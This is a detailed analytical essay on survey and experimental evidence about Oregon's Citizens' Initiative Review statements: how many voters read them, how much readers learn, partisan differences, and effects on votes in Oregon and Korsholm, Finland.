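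Forty-three percent of voters read the 2016 statement, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Oregon's Citizen Initiative Review (CIR) on Voter Decisions* (Wubbold, 2018), a master's thesis that brings together surveys from several elections. Readership seems to have leveled off at around two voters in five.

### Checking the figures

The numbers for 2010 and 2012 don't quite match the original evaluations. Gastil and Knobloch found that 42 percent of likely voters had heard of the reviews by the final week of the 2010 campaign, which fits the table. But they give 29 percent as the share of voters who felt the Measure 73 statement had *helped* them. They got this by multiplying three results: 87 percent of people who had voted had used the voters' pamphlet, three-quarters of those had read the statement, and 44 percent of the readers had found something in it that they might not otherwise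 have considered.

The first two steps alone would put readership at 65 percent, well above the share of voters who had even heard of the reviews. The most likely explanation is that the three-quarters were a share of the people who knew about the reviews, rather than of all pamphlet users. Readership would then be about 30 percent, close to the figure in the table, and far fewer than 29 percent of voters would have felt helped. The sample sizes support this explanation. As few as 85 readers rated the statements' helpfulness by phone, but if two-thirds to three-quarters of the survey's 320 pamphlet users had read the statements, there would have been more than 200 readers.

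*Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, 2013) reports that 53 percent of those who had voted read the statement on casinos (Measure 82) and 44 percent read the one on corporate tax refunds (Measure 85). Knobloch and colleagues repeated these figures in a later article. If they are right, at least 53 percent read one statement or the other, but Wubbold gives 43 percent for 2012 and 44 percent for 2014, citing *Building a More Informed Electorate* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015). The higher figures are hard to believe, because only 52 or 53 percent of those who had voted knew about the reviews, so practically all of them would have had to read the casino statement. Since Wubbold's source is a later report by some of the same researchers, they seem to have settled on the lower number.

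The samples are small, too. The 29 percent for 2010 is about 20 people out of 68, so with sampling error the true share could be anywhere from 18 to 40 percent. For 2012 and 2014 the margin is six or seven points either way. Readership probably rose between 2010 and 2012, though by an uncertain amount, and the one-point rise after that is too small to distinguish from chance.

These margins are also accurate only if the people who answered were a random selection, but more than nine in ten of those the pollsters tried to reach did not take part. The samples resembled the electorate in party, age and voting choices. In 2010, for example, support for Measure 73 in the phone sample was within two points of the actual result. But people willing to answer a pollster's questions about ballot measures probably also read more about them.

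### Did they really read it?

All of these figures depend on what people say they have read, and the question makes it easy to claim awareness. In 2012 the interviewers first told people that the pamphlet contained a one-page statement by citizen panels, then asked whether they were very aware, somewhat aware or not at all aware of the review, so anybody who vaguely remembered the pamphlet could say "somewhat".

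A survey in Massachusetts gives a stronger reason for doubt. The 2016 panel's statement was not in the state's voter guide. Yet in an online survey of 493 people who had already voted, 81 percent said they were aware of the review, and 80 percent of those said they had read the statement. Wubbold puts the implied readership at 55 percent of voters, although these two figures imply 65 percent. Either number is higher than in Oregon, where the state mailed the statement to every voter. The researchers were skeptical of the Massachusetts result, and online surveys in Colorado and Phoenix had produced similarly high numbers. Oregon's phone surveys used different methods, so their results may be less inflated, but they are probably still inflated to some degree.

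Oregon readers' recall is not very reassuring either. In the final week of the 2010 campaign, Gastil and Knobloch asked those who had read a statement which side the panel had taken. More than half didn't know, and most of the rest got it wrong. Some may have read the page carefully but forgotten or ignored the tally. Readers in the 2010 online survey recalled spending an average of 11 minutes on each statement, compared with three to six on each of the other sections about a measure. Most people could read the page in under five minutes, so these readers either studied it closely or overestimated the time.

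Gastil and Knobloch allowed for this somewhat when they tried to reconcile their survey results with the election results. They estimated that about 20 percent of voters read the Measure 73 statement thoroughly and another 20 percent considered it in part, some of them only through a newspaper or website. For Measure 74, on medical marijuana, they estimated that 15 percent read the statement thoroughly. They call these figures plausible approximations. For 2010, the estimates are probably more useful than a single readership figure.

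### How helpful readers found it

Most readers in 2012 and 2014 said the statement had helped them decide how to vote. *The Citizens' Initiative Review* gives the ratings for four measures:

| | Very helpful | Somewhat helpful | Made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 82, private casinos (2012) | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Measure 85, corporate tax refunds (2012) | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| Measure 90, top-two primaries (2014) | 14% | 42% | 44% |
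| Measure 92, labels for genetically engineered food (2014) | 13% | 45% | 42% |

The share of readers who found a statement very helpful fell by about half between the two elections. The presentation gives no reason, but Wubbold mentions a change in the survey that may account for some of the drop. In 2014 the researchers asked how *informative* the statement was, because they thought this came closer to the purpose of the reviews. 67 percent of readers found the Measure 90 statement at least somewhat informative and 63 percent said so of Measure 92, not far below the 2012 ratings for helpfulness. Only the top rating was much less common, at 12 and 14 percent.

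That doesn't fully explain the table, which has the old question printed above it and slightly different numbers for 2014. The presentation describes the 2014 data as pooled from several surveys, so some respondents may have answered one question and some the other. The 2014 numbers therefore aren't good evidence that that year's panels wrote worse statements.

The 2010 phone and online surveys gave different results, which Gastil and Knobloch attribute to the wording of the questions because they considered both samples sound. Just over half of the readers reached by phone found each part of the Measure 73 statement at least somewhat *helpful*. In the online survey, more than 80 percent called its key findings at least somewhat *important* to their decision. The gap was wider for Measure 74, with about a third of phone respondents calling the parts of the statement helpful and at least three-quarters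 of online respondents calling the findings important.

The ratings also depend on circumstances other than how well the panel writes its statement. The supporters of Measure 82 suspended their campaign in October 2012, and Knobloch and colleagues think this made the panel's analysis less important to many voters.

In 2014 the researchers interviewed 40 Oregon voters for about an hour each. The voters read one of that year's two statements and talked about how they usually decide how to vote. According to Wubbold, many found the official ballot titles confusing and were unsure what a yes or no vote would do. They said the statement was in "layman's terms" and helped them make sense of the rest of the pamphlet. The researchers used experiments to test whether the statement also taught voters anything.

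### Who reads it

Little evidence suggests that any group of voters reads the statements much more than others. The clearest difference was in 2010, when 65 percent of voters aged 40 or younger had heard of the reviews by the time they voted, compared with 47 percent of those aged 41 to 60 and 27 percent of those over 60. In 2012, Knobloch and colleagues found that readers were instead slightly older and more educated than other voters, but age and education would each account for only about one percent of the variation in who read the statements. In 2014, the researchers found no significant differences by age, education, income, sex or ethnicity.

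The 2010 age gap may have been due to chance. If only 68 people in that survey had already voted, the three age groups averaged about 23 people each. Small samples can also hide real differences. Among the 200 people who had voted in 2014, a readership gap between two groups of equal size would have had to reach about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance.

In 2010, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to know about the reviews. Regular users of the voters' pamphlet were no more likely to know about them than occasional users, which is odd because the statement was in the pamphlet. Perhaps regular users went straight to the sections they already knew, or perhaps the sample was too small to detect a difference.

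The statements seem to have been more useful to people who already knew a lot about politics. In the 2010 phone survey, 58 percent of the more knowledgeable readers said a statement had made them consider something new, compared with 37 percent of the less knowledgeable readers, the group legislators presumably most hoped to help.

### A page that arrives with the ballot

Most Oregonians who know about the reviews learn of them from the voters' pamphlet. *Improving Direct Democracy through the Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, 2018) reports on 247 voters who had heard of the reviews in 2014. Of these, 58 percent had first learned of them from the pamphlet, 17 percent from television or radio, 11 percent by word of mouth, 8 percent from a newspaper and 5 percent from social media or blogs.

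The timing is consistent with voters learning about the reviews from the pamphlet. In 2010, roughly 20 to 25 percent of voters had heard of the reviews before the pamphlet arrived in October. Two weeks before the 2012 election, 52 percent of people who had already voted knew about the reviews, which implies only about 37 percent among those who hadn't. Oregonians vote by mail, so they can fill in their ballots at home with the pamphlet beside them. Voters who have never heard of the panels can find the statement when they need it, without looking for it. On a website, the same statement would mostly reach people who already knew it was there or followed a link.

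If 87 percent of voters used the pamphlet in 2010 and about 29 percent read a statement, about two out of three pamphlet users missed or skipped it. After the 2012 election, Knobloch and colleagues recommended a more eye-catching layout and more publicity.

Readership was much higher in Korsholm, Finland. After the merger referendum there, the researchers who had organized the citizens' jury surveyed residents of voting age. Of the 244 who answered, 76 percent said they had read the jury's statement. Of those readers, 63 percent found it useful and 56 percent said it had given them new information. The researchers acknowledge that readers may have been more likely to return the survey. But the 24 percent response rate was much higher than in Oregon, and the sample was not limited to people who had voted.

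The Korsholm jury had several advantages. Residents were voting on a single local question that they had argued about for decades. The debate was so heated that it led to threats, and 76 percent of the electorate voted. The researchers mailed the statement to every voter in Swedish and Finnish, so it wasn't buried among dozens of other pages in an official booklet. Local and other news media covered the jury about 30 times, and the main Swedish-language newspaper printed the whole statement.

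In a small place, a newspaper can make many voters aware of a review. In 2014 Jackson County, Oregon, held its own pilot review of a ban on genetically engineered seeds. Wubbold reports that when researchers asked voters there where they had first learned of the review, 88 percent named the *Medford Mail Tribune*, which had printed the full statement.

It's impossible to tell how much the separate mailing contributed to Korsholm's readership, as opposed to the issue, the municipality's size or press coverage. Organizers in Oregon could test the effect of a separate mailing fairly cheaply by sending the page on its own to some randomly chosen households and comparing them with households that received only the pamphlet.

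## Do readers end up knowing more?

People who read a Citizens' Statement know a little more about the measure afterwards. They answer roughly ten more of every hundred true/false questions correctly, according to a 2023 study in which Gastil and colleagues pooled survey experiments on thirteen panels held in five US states between 2010 and 2018.

The experiments all followed the same plan. In the last month before an election, registered voters who hadn't yet voted took a survey about a real measure on their ballot. The researchers randomly chose some of them to see the panel's statement, while the others saw the official voter guide or nothing at all. Everyone then judged a short list of claims about the measure. In California, for example, Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, asked whether "Prop 10 establishes rent control boards in every California county".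 (It would only have allowed local governments to regulate rents.)

Respondents could call a claim definitely or probably true, call it definitely or probably false, or say they didn't know. Correct answers scored +2 if confident and +1 if hesitant, wrong answers scored −2 or −1 on the same basis, and "don't know" scored 0. The scale therefore penalizes confident mistakes more than ignorance, which makes sense for a tool meant to counter misleading advertising. The 10,872 voters produced 67,120 scores across 82 claims, or about six per voter.

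Random assignment is the main strength of this design. If researchers had just compared readers with non-readers, the readers might have known more only because well-informed people were more likely to read the page. Here the researchers chose at random who saw it, so the two groups should have started with about the same knowledge.

### How large the gain is

The main result is an odds ratio of 1.45, which here means that correct answers rose from 44 percent without the statement to 53 percent with it, a gain of nine percentage points. It does not mean 45 percent more correct answers, because the odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number that are wrong or "don't know". Without the statement, the odds were 44/56, or about 0.79. Multiplying by 1.45 gives about 1.14, or 114 correct answers for every 100 that are wrong or "don't know", which is 53 percent of all answers.

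Gastil and colleagues put the gain at about 10 points, which fits. But in the same paragraph they write that readers chose the correct option about 60 percent of the time, which would be a gain of 16 points, so the two figures can't describe the same comparison.

A likely explanation comes from the supplement to *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, a later analysis of the same data by Ársælsson and Gastil (2025). Their statistical models don't adjust for which ballot measure a question was about, and the coefficients imply that the share of correct answers rose from about 44 percent to between 57 and 59 percent. Leaving out that adjustment can matter because about three-quarters of respondents in California saw the statement, compared with half or fewer in other surveys. If the surveys with easier questions showed the statement to a larger share of people, the raw totals would make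 it look more useful than it was.

The average scores also suggest this. Without adjustment, non-readers averaged 0.21 on the scale and readers 0.55, a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations. When the researchers estimated the effect separately for each measure, the average was only 0.18. They don't offer this explanation, so the "about 60 percent" may have another source, but 10 points is the safer figure.

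By social science conventions, 0.18 standard deviations is a small effect. On the scale from −2 to +2, it is about a fifth of a point per claim, equivalent to one reader in five moving up a single step, such as from "don't know" to "probably true" on a true claim. On a quiz of six claims, the average reader's score would be a little over half an answer higher than the average non-reader's.

The gain looks more respectable given how little voters knew without the page. Wrong answers fell by about 8 points, or 27 percent, so about 30 percent of answers must have been wrong to begin with. Excluding "don't knows", non-readers were right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for readers and 50 percent for random guessing.

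The largest increase was in answers that were both correct and confident. That is welcome if the statement is accurate, but panels can print claims that turn out to be disputable, as shown by the two incompatible estimates of who would pay the Measure 97 tax.

### Which facts got through

Readers scored higher than non-readers on twelve of the thirteen measures, but not on Measure 73, the sentencing proposal that the first official panel reviewed. The study doesn't explain why. That panel was still working out its format, and its most contested claims were about costs and deterrence, where the panelists had struggled to judge the evidence. With only one such measure, though, it's hard to say whether the problem was the page or the questions.

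Gastil and colleagues write that they included every CIR, but the list of surveys in the Ársælsson and Gastil supplement is missing two of the fifteen US panels, the one on Measure 74 (medical marijuana) and the 2014 Phoenix panel on pensions. Their absence probably doesn't change the average much, but Measure 74 was the only other review in 2010, so its results would have helped show whether the first year's statements generally taught readers little.

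The modest overall effect is an average of results that vary much more from claim to claim. Of the 82 claims, 69 had enough respondents for a good chance of detecting a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations). Readers did significantly better on 33 of these, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. On another 33 there was no significant difference, and the average gain was only 0.09. On the remaining three, readers did significantly worse, by an average of 0.30.

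The negative results on those three claims are weak evidence that the statements misled people, although the authors write that reading "backfired" in a few cases. At the usual threshold, about 5 percent of tests come out significant even when there is no real effect. With 69 tests, that would mean three or four false alarms, about half of them in the wrong direction. Three negative results are not far above that, but 33 positive ones are far more than chance would produce.

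The researchers then applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. Twenty-one of the gains remained statistically significant, and none of the losses did. The correction is conservative, so some of the other twelve gains are probably real too. To avoid misleading anyone, a panel could still test its draft on a few hundred voters before printing it, since fixing a confusing sentence is much easier than detecting one after printing.

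### Is it better than the official guide?

Voters in many states already receive an official guide explaining each measure, so a panel is worth its cost only if its statement adds something. On six measures, the researchers could compare people who read only the panel's statement with people who read only the official guide. The statement readers got 50 percent of answers right and the guide readers got 44 percent, an odds ratio of 1.32.

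Oregon prints both texts in one pamphlet, however, so the more relevant comparison is between people who read both and people who read only the guide. This difference was larger. People who read both got about 60 percent correct, and people who read only the guide got 49 percent, an odds ratio of 1.62. Reading the statement, compared with reading nothing, had an odds ratio of 1.58. These comparisons use different sets of measures, which is why the guide-only group scored 44 percent in one and 49 percent in another, and one shouldn't read much into the exact order of the ratios.

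The 2018 surveys, which are part of the pooled data, show how uneven the added value can be. Már and Gastil compared the statement with the official pamphlet on Portland's housing bond, a Massachusetts proposal to limit the number of patients per nurse, and California's rent control measure. The table gives average knowledge in standard deviations above or below the average for that survey:

| | Portland | Massachusetts | California |
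|---|---|---|---|
| Pamphlet only | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Statement only | 0.10 | Not tested | 0.02 |
| Both | −0.09 | 0.19 | Not tested |
| Could chance explain the differences? | Easily (p = 0.58) | Hardly (p < 0.001) | Easily (p = 0.40) |

Only Massachusetts shows a clear gain. Már and Gastil write that the average person there gave incorrect answers after reading the pamphlet alone and correct ones after reading both texts. This is a mistake, or at least unsupported by their numbers, because they had rescaled the scores so that zero was the sample average. A negative score therefore means below-average knowledge, not mostly wrong answers.

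The results from Portland and California are weak evidence against the statements. Each of the three Portland groups had about 70 people, and a study would need nearly 500 per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The California survey was larger but could still easily have missed an effect of that size. Still, both results suggest that one shouldn't promise legislators a noticeable improvement on every measure.

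An earlier experiment gave a much more favorable result. In 2012, Knobloch and colleagues divided 400 Oregon voters into four equal groups and tested their knowledge of Measure 85, which concerned corporate tax refunds. One group read the panel's statement, another read the official explanatory and financial statements, a third read the arguments that campaigns pay to print in the pamphlet, and the fourth read nothing. On average, people who read the panel's statement answered twice as many of the ten questions correctly as those who read nothing, and they did better on nine of the ten. Their score for confident, correct answers was also more than double that of every other group. The experiment covered only one measure, with about 100 people in each group, so the pooled result is a better guide to the effect of a typical statement.

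All of these comparisons give the panel a built-in advantage. Ársælsson and Gastil acknowledge that the tests used claims that appeared in the statements. So someone who has just read the statement has seen material that the test covers, while someone who has read the official guide may not have. If the researchers had taken their questions from the guide, its readers would presumably have done better.

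A defender of the CIR could reply that a test on the panel's facts is fair because the panel's job is to find the facts voters most need. Such a test does seem fair for checking whether readers absorb what the panel tells them, but it doesn't show that they understand the measure better overall than readers of the guide do. An independent group could settle this by writing questions from the text of the measure and the campaign debate before the panel meets.

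It's also unclear how much of the gain depends on the panel. The official guides often use technical language, and officials who must appear neutral may avoid saying what a measure would do in practice. A clear page by a journalist or a librarian might teach voters just as much. It would be cheaper than paying two dozen people to meet for most of a week, so it's surprising that none of these experiments included one. People who read both texts also read more than people who had only the guide, so some of the 11-point difference may come from the extra page rather than from who wrote it.

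This comparison would be easy to arrange for a vote on an AI norm, such as when a chatbot should alert the emergency services. One group of voters could read a panel's page on the question, and another group could read a page of the same length written by a professional editor from the same evidence. If both groups learned the same amount about false alarms and missed emergencies, the case for the panel would have to rest on trust or on its judgment about values.

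### Do people learn facts their party dislikes?

A briefing would be of limited use if voters accepted only the parts that suited them. In what psychologists call directional motivated reasoning, people accept information that supports what they or their group already believe and look for reasons to dismiss the rest. People may instead have an accuracy motivation, a wish to get the facts right even when the facts are inconvenient. Both theories predict that some voters will learn from a statement, but they differ on which voters will.

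Gastil and colleagues reasoned that if people read in a partisan way, the party that already knew more should gain more from the statement, and the party that knew less should ignore it. Among people who saw no information, Democrats scored slightly higher than Republicans (0.18 compared with 0.13). Reading the statement improved both parties' scores at about the same rate, although the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a modest difference.

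An average over many claims can hide partisan reading. If Democrats learned only the facts that help their side and Republicans only those that help theirs, the two groups could still gain equally overall. The researchers therefore also looked at 18 single claims from the Oregon and Colorado surveys on labels for genetically engineered food, each with enough respondents to detect even a very small effect. Before reading the statement, the parties differed clearly on only three claims, with Democrats ahead each time. Republicans seemed to catch up on one of the three after reading it, but this result disappeared after correction for multiple tests. The gap did not grow on any claim.

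This is reassuring but not much of a test. The parties differed on only three facts out of 18, so food labeling hardly required people to give up a cherished partisan belief. According to the paper, the CIR should work best where mistaken beliefs haven't yet become ideological convictions. The evidence supports the claim that statements inform both parties about equally on measures of this kind, but it doesn't show what would happen with, say, a measure on election fraud.

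An experiment outside the CIR shows that people can respond to facts despite their partisan identity. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes the experiment, which involved 871 Republicans just before the 2024 presidential election. Those who received accurate information about elections became considerably more confident in the integrity of both the 2020 election and the coming one than a control group that had engaged with general political information. The effects were between 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations, several times larger than the average effect of a Citizens' Statement, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because the researchers measured confidence in elections rather than answers to factual questions.

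Ársælsson and Gastil give the risks and benefits of AI as an example of a subject that seems non-political now but will probably become politicized once policymakers take it up. If they are right, a panel on AI norms would have an easier task before the parties take sides.

### Who learns more

As the CIR's supporters expected, the pooled data show that people with more faith in political discussion among ordinary citizens learned more from the statement. The researchers measured this faith by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that everyday people from different parties can have civil conversations about politics. Gastil and colleagues conclude that such confidence helps people accept what a panel of their peers has found.

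The conclusion goes further than the data. The study randomized who saw the statement but not who had faith in deliberation, and people with that faith may simply read more carefully. In the 2018 surveys, Már and Gastil asked directly how far people would trust randomly selected citizen panels, and those with more trust didn't gain significantly more knowledge. In Massachusetts, the only state with a clear gain, there was a hint that people with more trust gained less. Both studies at least suggest that skeptics can learn from these statements too.

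Critics of deliberation have long worried that it mainly serves people who already have advantages. Ársælsson and Gastil tested this with the pooled data and found no difference in gains by sex, age, education or interest in politics. In the 2010 phone survey, however, politically knowledgeable readers were more likely to say that a statement had made them consider something new. Less knowledgeable readers may have learned as much but been less inclined to say so, or the phone survey may have been too small to be reliable.

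Ársælsson and Gastil found somewhat smaller gains among Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents than among white respondents. The share of answers that were both correct and confident was about 10 percentage points higher for white readers than for white non-readers, while the difference among Hispanic respondents was about 7 points. Middle-income respondents also gained a little more than the poorest. Neither lower faith in deliberation nor different prior knowledge explained the ethnic gaps. They suggest that members of minorities may doubt whether a mostly white panel of 20 to 24 people would have considered their concerns.

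That may be so, but readers don't see the panel's ethnic breakdown, and the evidence for the finding is weak. The gaps only just reach statistical significance, and none of the three would remain significant under the correction that the 2023 study applied to its individual claims. About 80 percent of the scores came from white respondents, so the estimates for the other groups are less precise. A survey with larger minority samples would be needed to tell whether there is a real problem. All the groups did learn something from the page.

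### Outside the survey

Most of the respondents belonged to online panels run by Qualtrics, a survey company, and the researchers showed them the statement. In an election, voters have to find it among the other pages of a pamphlet, and only about two in five do. If those readers gain 10 points and everyone else gains nothing, the average voter gains about 4. That is still a lot of correct answers in an electorate of millions, but far too few to make the public well informed.

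The gain for real readers could also differ from the gain in the experiments. Some participants probably clicked through to the questions without reading the statement, so voters who choose to read it at home may pay more attention and learn more. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who had already seen the official guide or the statement. This keeps the comparison clean, but it also removes many of the people who use the guide most, who are presumably the most likely to come across a panel's statement in an election. They may already know some of what it contains, and so learn less from it.

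It is also unclear how long the knowledge lasts. The researchers tested people right after the reading, so they measured what people could learn from a page they had just seen. In the Republican experiment, the effect on confidence in elections was still there two weeks later, after the vote. That is encouraging, but the respondents' candidate had won in the meantime, and a belief about whether elections are honest may be easier to keep than a figure about hospital staffing. Research on fact-checks suggests that much of the initial effect fades within weeks.

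Forgetting may not matter much for Oregonians who read the statement while they fill in their ballots at home. It matters more for people who read the pamphlet when it arrives and vote two weeks later, or who vote at a polling station. An online vote on an AI norm could avoid the problem by showing the statement on the same screen as the question. Gastil and colleagues recommend that future studies test the same voters before and after they read a statement and follow them over time. Such studies would also show whether the statement corrects mistaken beliefs or mostly makes people surer of what they already thought.

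The field is small, and nearly all of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Gastil co-authored every CIR experiment described here, and the 2025 study reanalyzed the same data as the 2023 one. In 2012, Ned Crosby and several people from Healthy Democracy commented on the design of the research. Ársælsson and Gastil cite a 2020 study by Jane Suiter and colleagues as showing that a similar panel in Ireland also increased public knowledge, but Már and Gastil thank Suiter for help with their 2018 work.

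The results may still be right. Random assignment leaves researchers little room to influence who sees the statement, and they reported the failure on Measure 73 and the three claims on which readers did worse. They have also published the data and code, so a skeptic can rerun the analysis. But the researchers chose the questions, and a reanalysis can't change those. The most useful independent study would therefore be a new experiment with questions written by people who have no stake in the CIR.

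## Does the statement change votes, and does it work on moral questions?

Some voters change their minds after reading a Citizens' Statement. In experiments on Oregon's 2010 sentencing measure and on the 2019 merger referendum in Korsholm, Finland, researchers gave the relevant statement to randomly chosen voters. Those voters were much less likely to support the proposal than voters who hadn't received it. Both experiments were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Researchers have also tested a statement on a moral question, Ireland's ban on blasphemy, but they reported what readers knew and felt, not how they planned to vote.

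### The experiment on Measure 73

In the last weeks of the 2010 campaign, Gastil and Knobloch ran an online experiment with 431 Oregonians who had neither voted nor read the voters' pamphlet. They divided them at random into four groups. One group saw nothing, another saw the secretary of state's letter introducing the pamphlet, a third saw the official summary of Measure 73 with its cost estimate, and the last saw the Citizens' Statement. Everyone then answered the same questions:

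| | Nothing, or only the letter | Official summary and costs | Citizens' Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to vote yes, among those who chose a side | 66–69% | 66% | 40% |
| Ready to answer yes or no at first | 56% | 74% | 45% |
| Felt they had enough information | 43–46% | 66% | 43–46% |

Support was 26 points lower among people who read the statement than among people who read the official summary, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. It's less clear how many people the percentages describe. Gastil later wrote that the statement doubled the number of voters "at least leaning" against the measure, so the first row probably includes people who were unsure at first and then named the side they leaned toward. If it includes only people who gave a firm answer, the 40 percent comes from about 48 people, and the true figure could easily be 14 points higher or lower. Leaving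 out the undecided also weakens the comparison a little, because the people willing to choose a side may have differed from group to group, even though random assignment made the four full groups alike.

The official summary made people more certain without changing their support. People who read the panel's page were the least ready to commit themselves, and they felt no better informed than people who had read nothing. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a voter who discovers problems in a popular measure has good reason to hesitate. But organizers shouldn't promise legislators that a review will make voters feel confident.

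Some respondents had already given their opinion in August, so Gastil and Knobloch could see whose views changed. Among early opponents, 93 percent still opposed the measure, whether or not they had read the statement. Among early supporters, 71 percent of those who read the statement stayed in favor, compared with 88 percent of those who didn't. Undecided respondents changed most, with 78 percent of those who read the statement coming out against the measure, compared with 47 percent of the rest. These subgroups must have been small, but the pattern is plausible, since people without a firm opinion have less to give up.

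Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, report that reading the statement also influenced voters' knowledge and how they traded off one value against another. With Measure 73, for example, voters had to decide how much public money to spend on keeping repeat offenders in prison longer. Gastil believes the statement made people's views more coherent by pointing out consequences of the law that weren't obvious from its title.

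In the pooled experiments, Measure 73 was the only measure on which readers did not score higher on knowledge than non-readers. The two studies may have scored the answers differently. Still, Measure 73 has the best-documented effect on votes and the weakest evidence of learning, so one can't assume that voters turned against it because they knew more facts.

### What the phone survey adds

Gastil and Knobloch also interviewed voters by phone throughout the campaign. Among 114 people who had used the voters' pamphlet, they compared those who had read the Measure 73 statement with those who hadn't, adjusting for gender, age, income, education, political knowledge and relevant values. The odds that a reader supported the measure were about 0.22 times the odds for a non-reader. If 66 percent of non-readers supported it, about 30 percent of readers would have. But the 95 percent confidence interval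 runs from 0.05 to 0.89, so support among readers could have been from 9 to 63 percent.

Readers also held different beliefs from non-readers. One of the panel's key findings was that longer mandatory sentences have little or no deterrent effect. Among people who had not read the statement, 61 percent rejected this claim, compared with 41 percent of readers. The difference suggests that readers remembered at least part of the statement.

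The association is weaker evidence than the experiment because voters chose whether to read the statement. Someone who already doubted Measure 73 may have looked for criticism and found the panel's page, and researchers can't adjust for doubts they didn't ask about.

Gastil and colleagues acknowledge that the phone survey produced some mixed findings. The results for Measure 74, on medical marijuana dispensaries, are hard to interpret. Readers of the statement were more likely than non-readers to believe four claims in favor of the measure, including that it would pay for itself and would relieve some patients' pain. Yet their odds of supporting it were only about 0.17 times those of non-readers.

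Gastil and Knobloch suggest that the claims people remembered for the survey may not have been the ones that influenced their votes. The page's first key finding was that the measure's language "lacks clarity on regulation, operation, and enforcement," and 23 of the 24 panelists agreed. A reader could accept that marijuana helps patients and still reject a badly written law. Skeptics may also have been more likely to read the page.

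To estimate the effect on the election itself, Gastil and Knobloch combined the experiment, the phone survey and the official results. They put support for Measure 73 at 66 percent among voters unaware of the statement, 50 percent among those who had partly considered it and 35 percent among those who had read it thoroughly. They estimated that these groups made up 60, 20 and 20 percent of voters, which gives overall support of 57 percent, matching the election result. If everyone had voted like the unaware group, support would have been 66 percent, so the statement would have lowered it by about nine points. By the same reasoning, the statement would have lowered support for Measure 74 by about three points.

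The researchers chose these figures to fit the result, so the match doesn't confirm them. Gastil has since written that the data don't allow a precise estimate of the net effect, because nobody knows exactly how many people read the page. The researchers' practical conclusion, that without the review Measure 73 would have passed and Measure 74 would probably have failed, is safer than their percentages.

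### Did the voters agree with the panels?

A simpler way to judge the reviews would be to check whether voters followed the panels. All seven official Oregon panels published enough information to make the comparison, and voters came down on the same side as the majority in four cases:

| Measure | Panel, for and against | Panel's yes share | Voters' yes share | Same side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
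| 73, mandatory sentences (2010) | 3–21 | 13% | 57% | No |
| 74, marijuana dispensaries (2010) | 13–11 | 54% | 44% | No |
| 82, private casinos (2012) | 7–17 | 29% | 28% | Yes |
| 85, corporate tax refunds (2012) | 19–5 | 79% | 60% | Yes |
| 90, top-two primaries (2014) | 5–14 | 26% | 32% | Yes |
| 92, labels for genetically engineered food (2014) | 9–11 | 45% | Just under 50% | Yes |
| 97, corporate tax (2016) | 11–9 | 55% | 41% | No |

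We can infer almost nothing about the statement's influence from this, because a panel is a sample of the electorate and its members hear many of the same arguments as other voters. The two will often agree even if nobody reads the statement. On Measure 82 the shares were almost identical, but the supporters had suspended their campaign in October, and voters might well have rejected the casinos without a panel.

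Disagreement between voters and the panel doesn't show that a review failed, either. Voters passed Measure 73 against the panel's advice, yet it's the case with the best evidence that a statement reduced support. For Measure 74, the phone survey suggests that the statement moved readers away from the panel majority's position. Judging the reviews by whether the vote matched the panel's position would count both as failures to influence voters.

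Several of the majorities were also fragile. The panels on Measures 74, 92 and 97 each split by two votes, so one panelist changing sides would have produced a tie. The tally may not matter much to voters who read the statement. *Scaling up Deliberation* (Suiter, Muradova and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of the US experiments in which seeing how a panel had voted did not by itself predict any change in voters' judgments. The content of the statement mattered more.

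Measuring the statement's influence requires knowing how people would have voted without it. An election result can't show this, but an experiment can, by including a group that doesn't receive the statement.

### How a small shift can decide an election

A statement's effect on the final result is the share of voters who read it multiplied by the net shift among them. If 8 percent of readers switch from no to yes and 3 percent switch from yes to no, the net shift is 5 points toward yes. In 2014, 44 percent of voters said they had read at least one statement. If all of them had read the same one and shifted by that amount, the statewide yes share would have risen by 0.44 × 5, or 2.2 points.

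That wouldn't matter on most measures. Measure 90, for example, received only 32 percent of the vote, so a statement that reached 44 percent of voters would have had to raise support among them by about 41 points to produce a majority.

Measure 92, by contrast, lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million after a recount, a margin of less than 0.06 percentage points. A gain of 2.2 points would have moved about 33,000 voters to yes and passed the measure easily. It would have passed if just 419 voters, or about one in every 1,600 readers, had switched from no to yes.

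This doesn't show that the panel defeated Measure 92, because the 5 points are an assumption and the statement could have moved readers in either direction or not at all. With a margin this small, many other things could also have decided the result, such as additional television advertising. But legislators should assume that a review will occasionally decide an election, even if its usual effect is modest, and that nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether it did.

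### Korsholm and the three routes to a changed vote

The researchers in Korsholm wanted to know whether a statement changes votes and why. Their citizens' jury had 21 members and met on two weekends in February 2019. It wrote a page of key facts with three arguments for the merger and three against, but made no recommendation.

Six days before the statement's public release, Christensen, Leino and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 residents for *Knowledge, Trust or Perspectives* (2022). They mailed the statement and a questionnaire to 500 of them and the questionnaire alone to the other 500. The control group had only four or five days to reply, because later answers might have come from people who had seen the published statement. After discarding late replies, the researchers had 97 respondents who had received the statement and 77 who hadn't.

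About 61 percent of the first group intended to vote against the merger, compared with 45 percent of the control group. The 16-point difference is adjusted for slight differences in gender and education between the groups. Without that adjustment, the difference was 13 points and the evidence for an effect was somewhat weaker (p = 0.08 instead of 0.045). Even the adjusted result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from almost zero to about 32 points.

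If 76 percent of voters read the statement, as the later survey of residents suggests, and it moved them by 16 points, then by the calculation in the previous section it added about 12 points to the no vote. The no vote was 61 percent in the referendum, so without the statement the result would have been close to a tie. However, the 16-point estimate is based on the answers of fewer than 200 people, too few to support such a large conclusion with much confidence. Christensen and colleagues point out that the no share among those who received the page was very close to the referendum result, but there were three weeks of campaigning between those answers and the vote, so the match may well be a coincidence.

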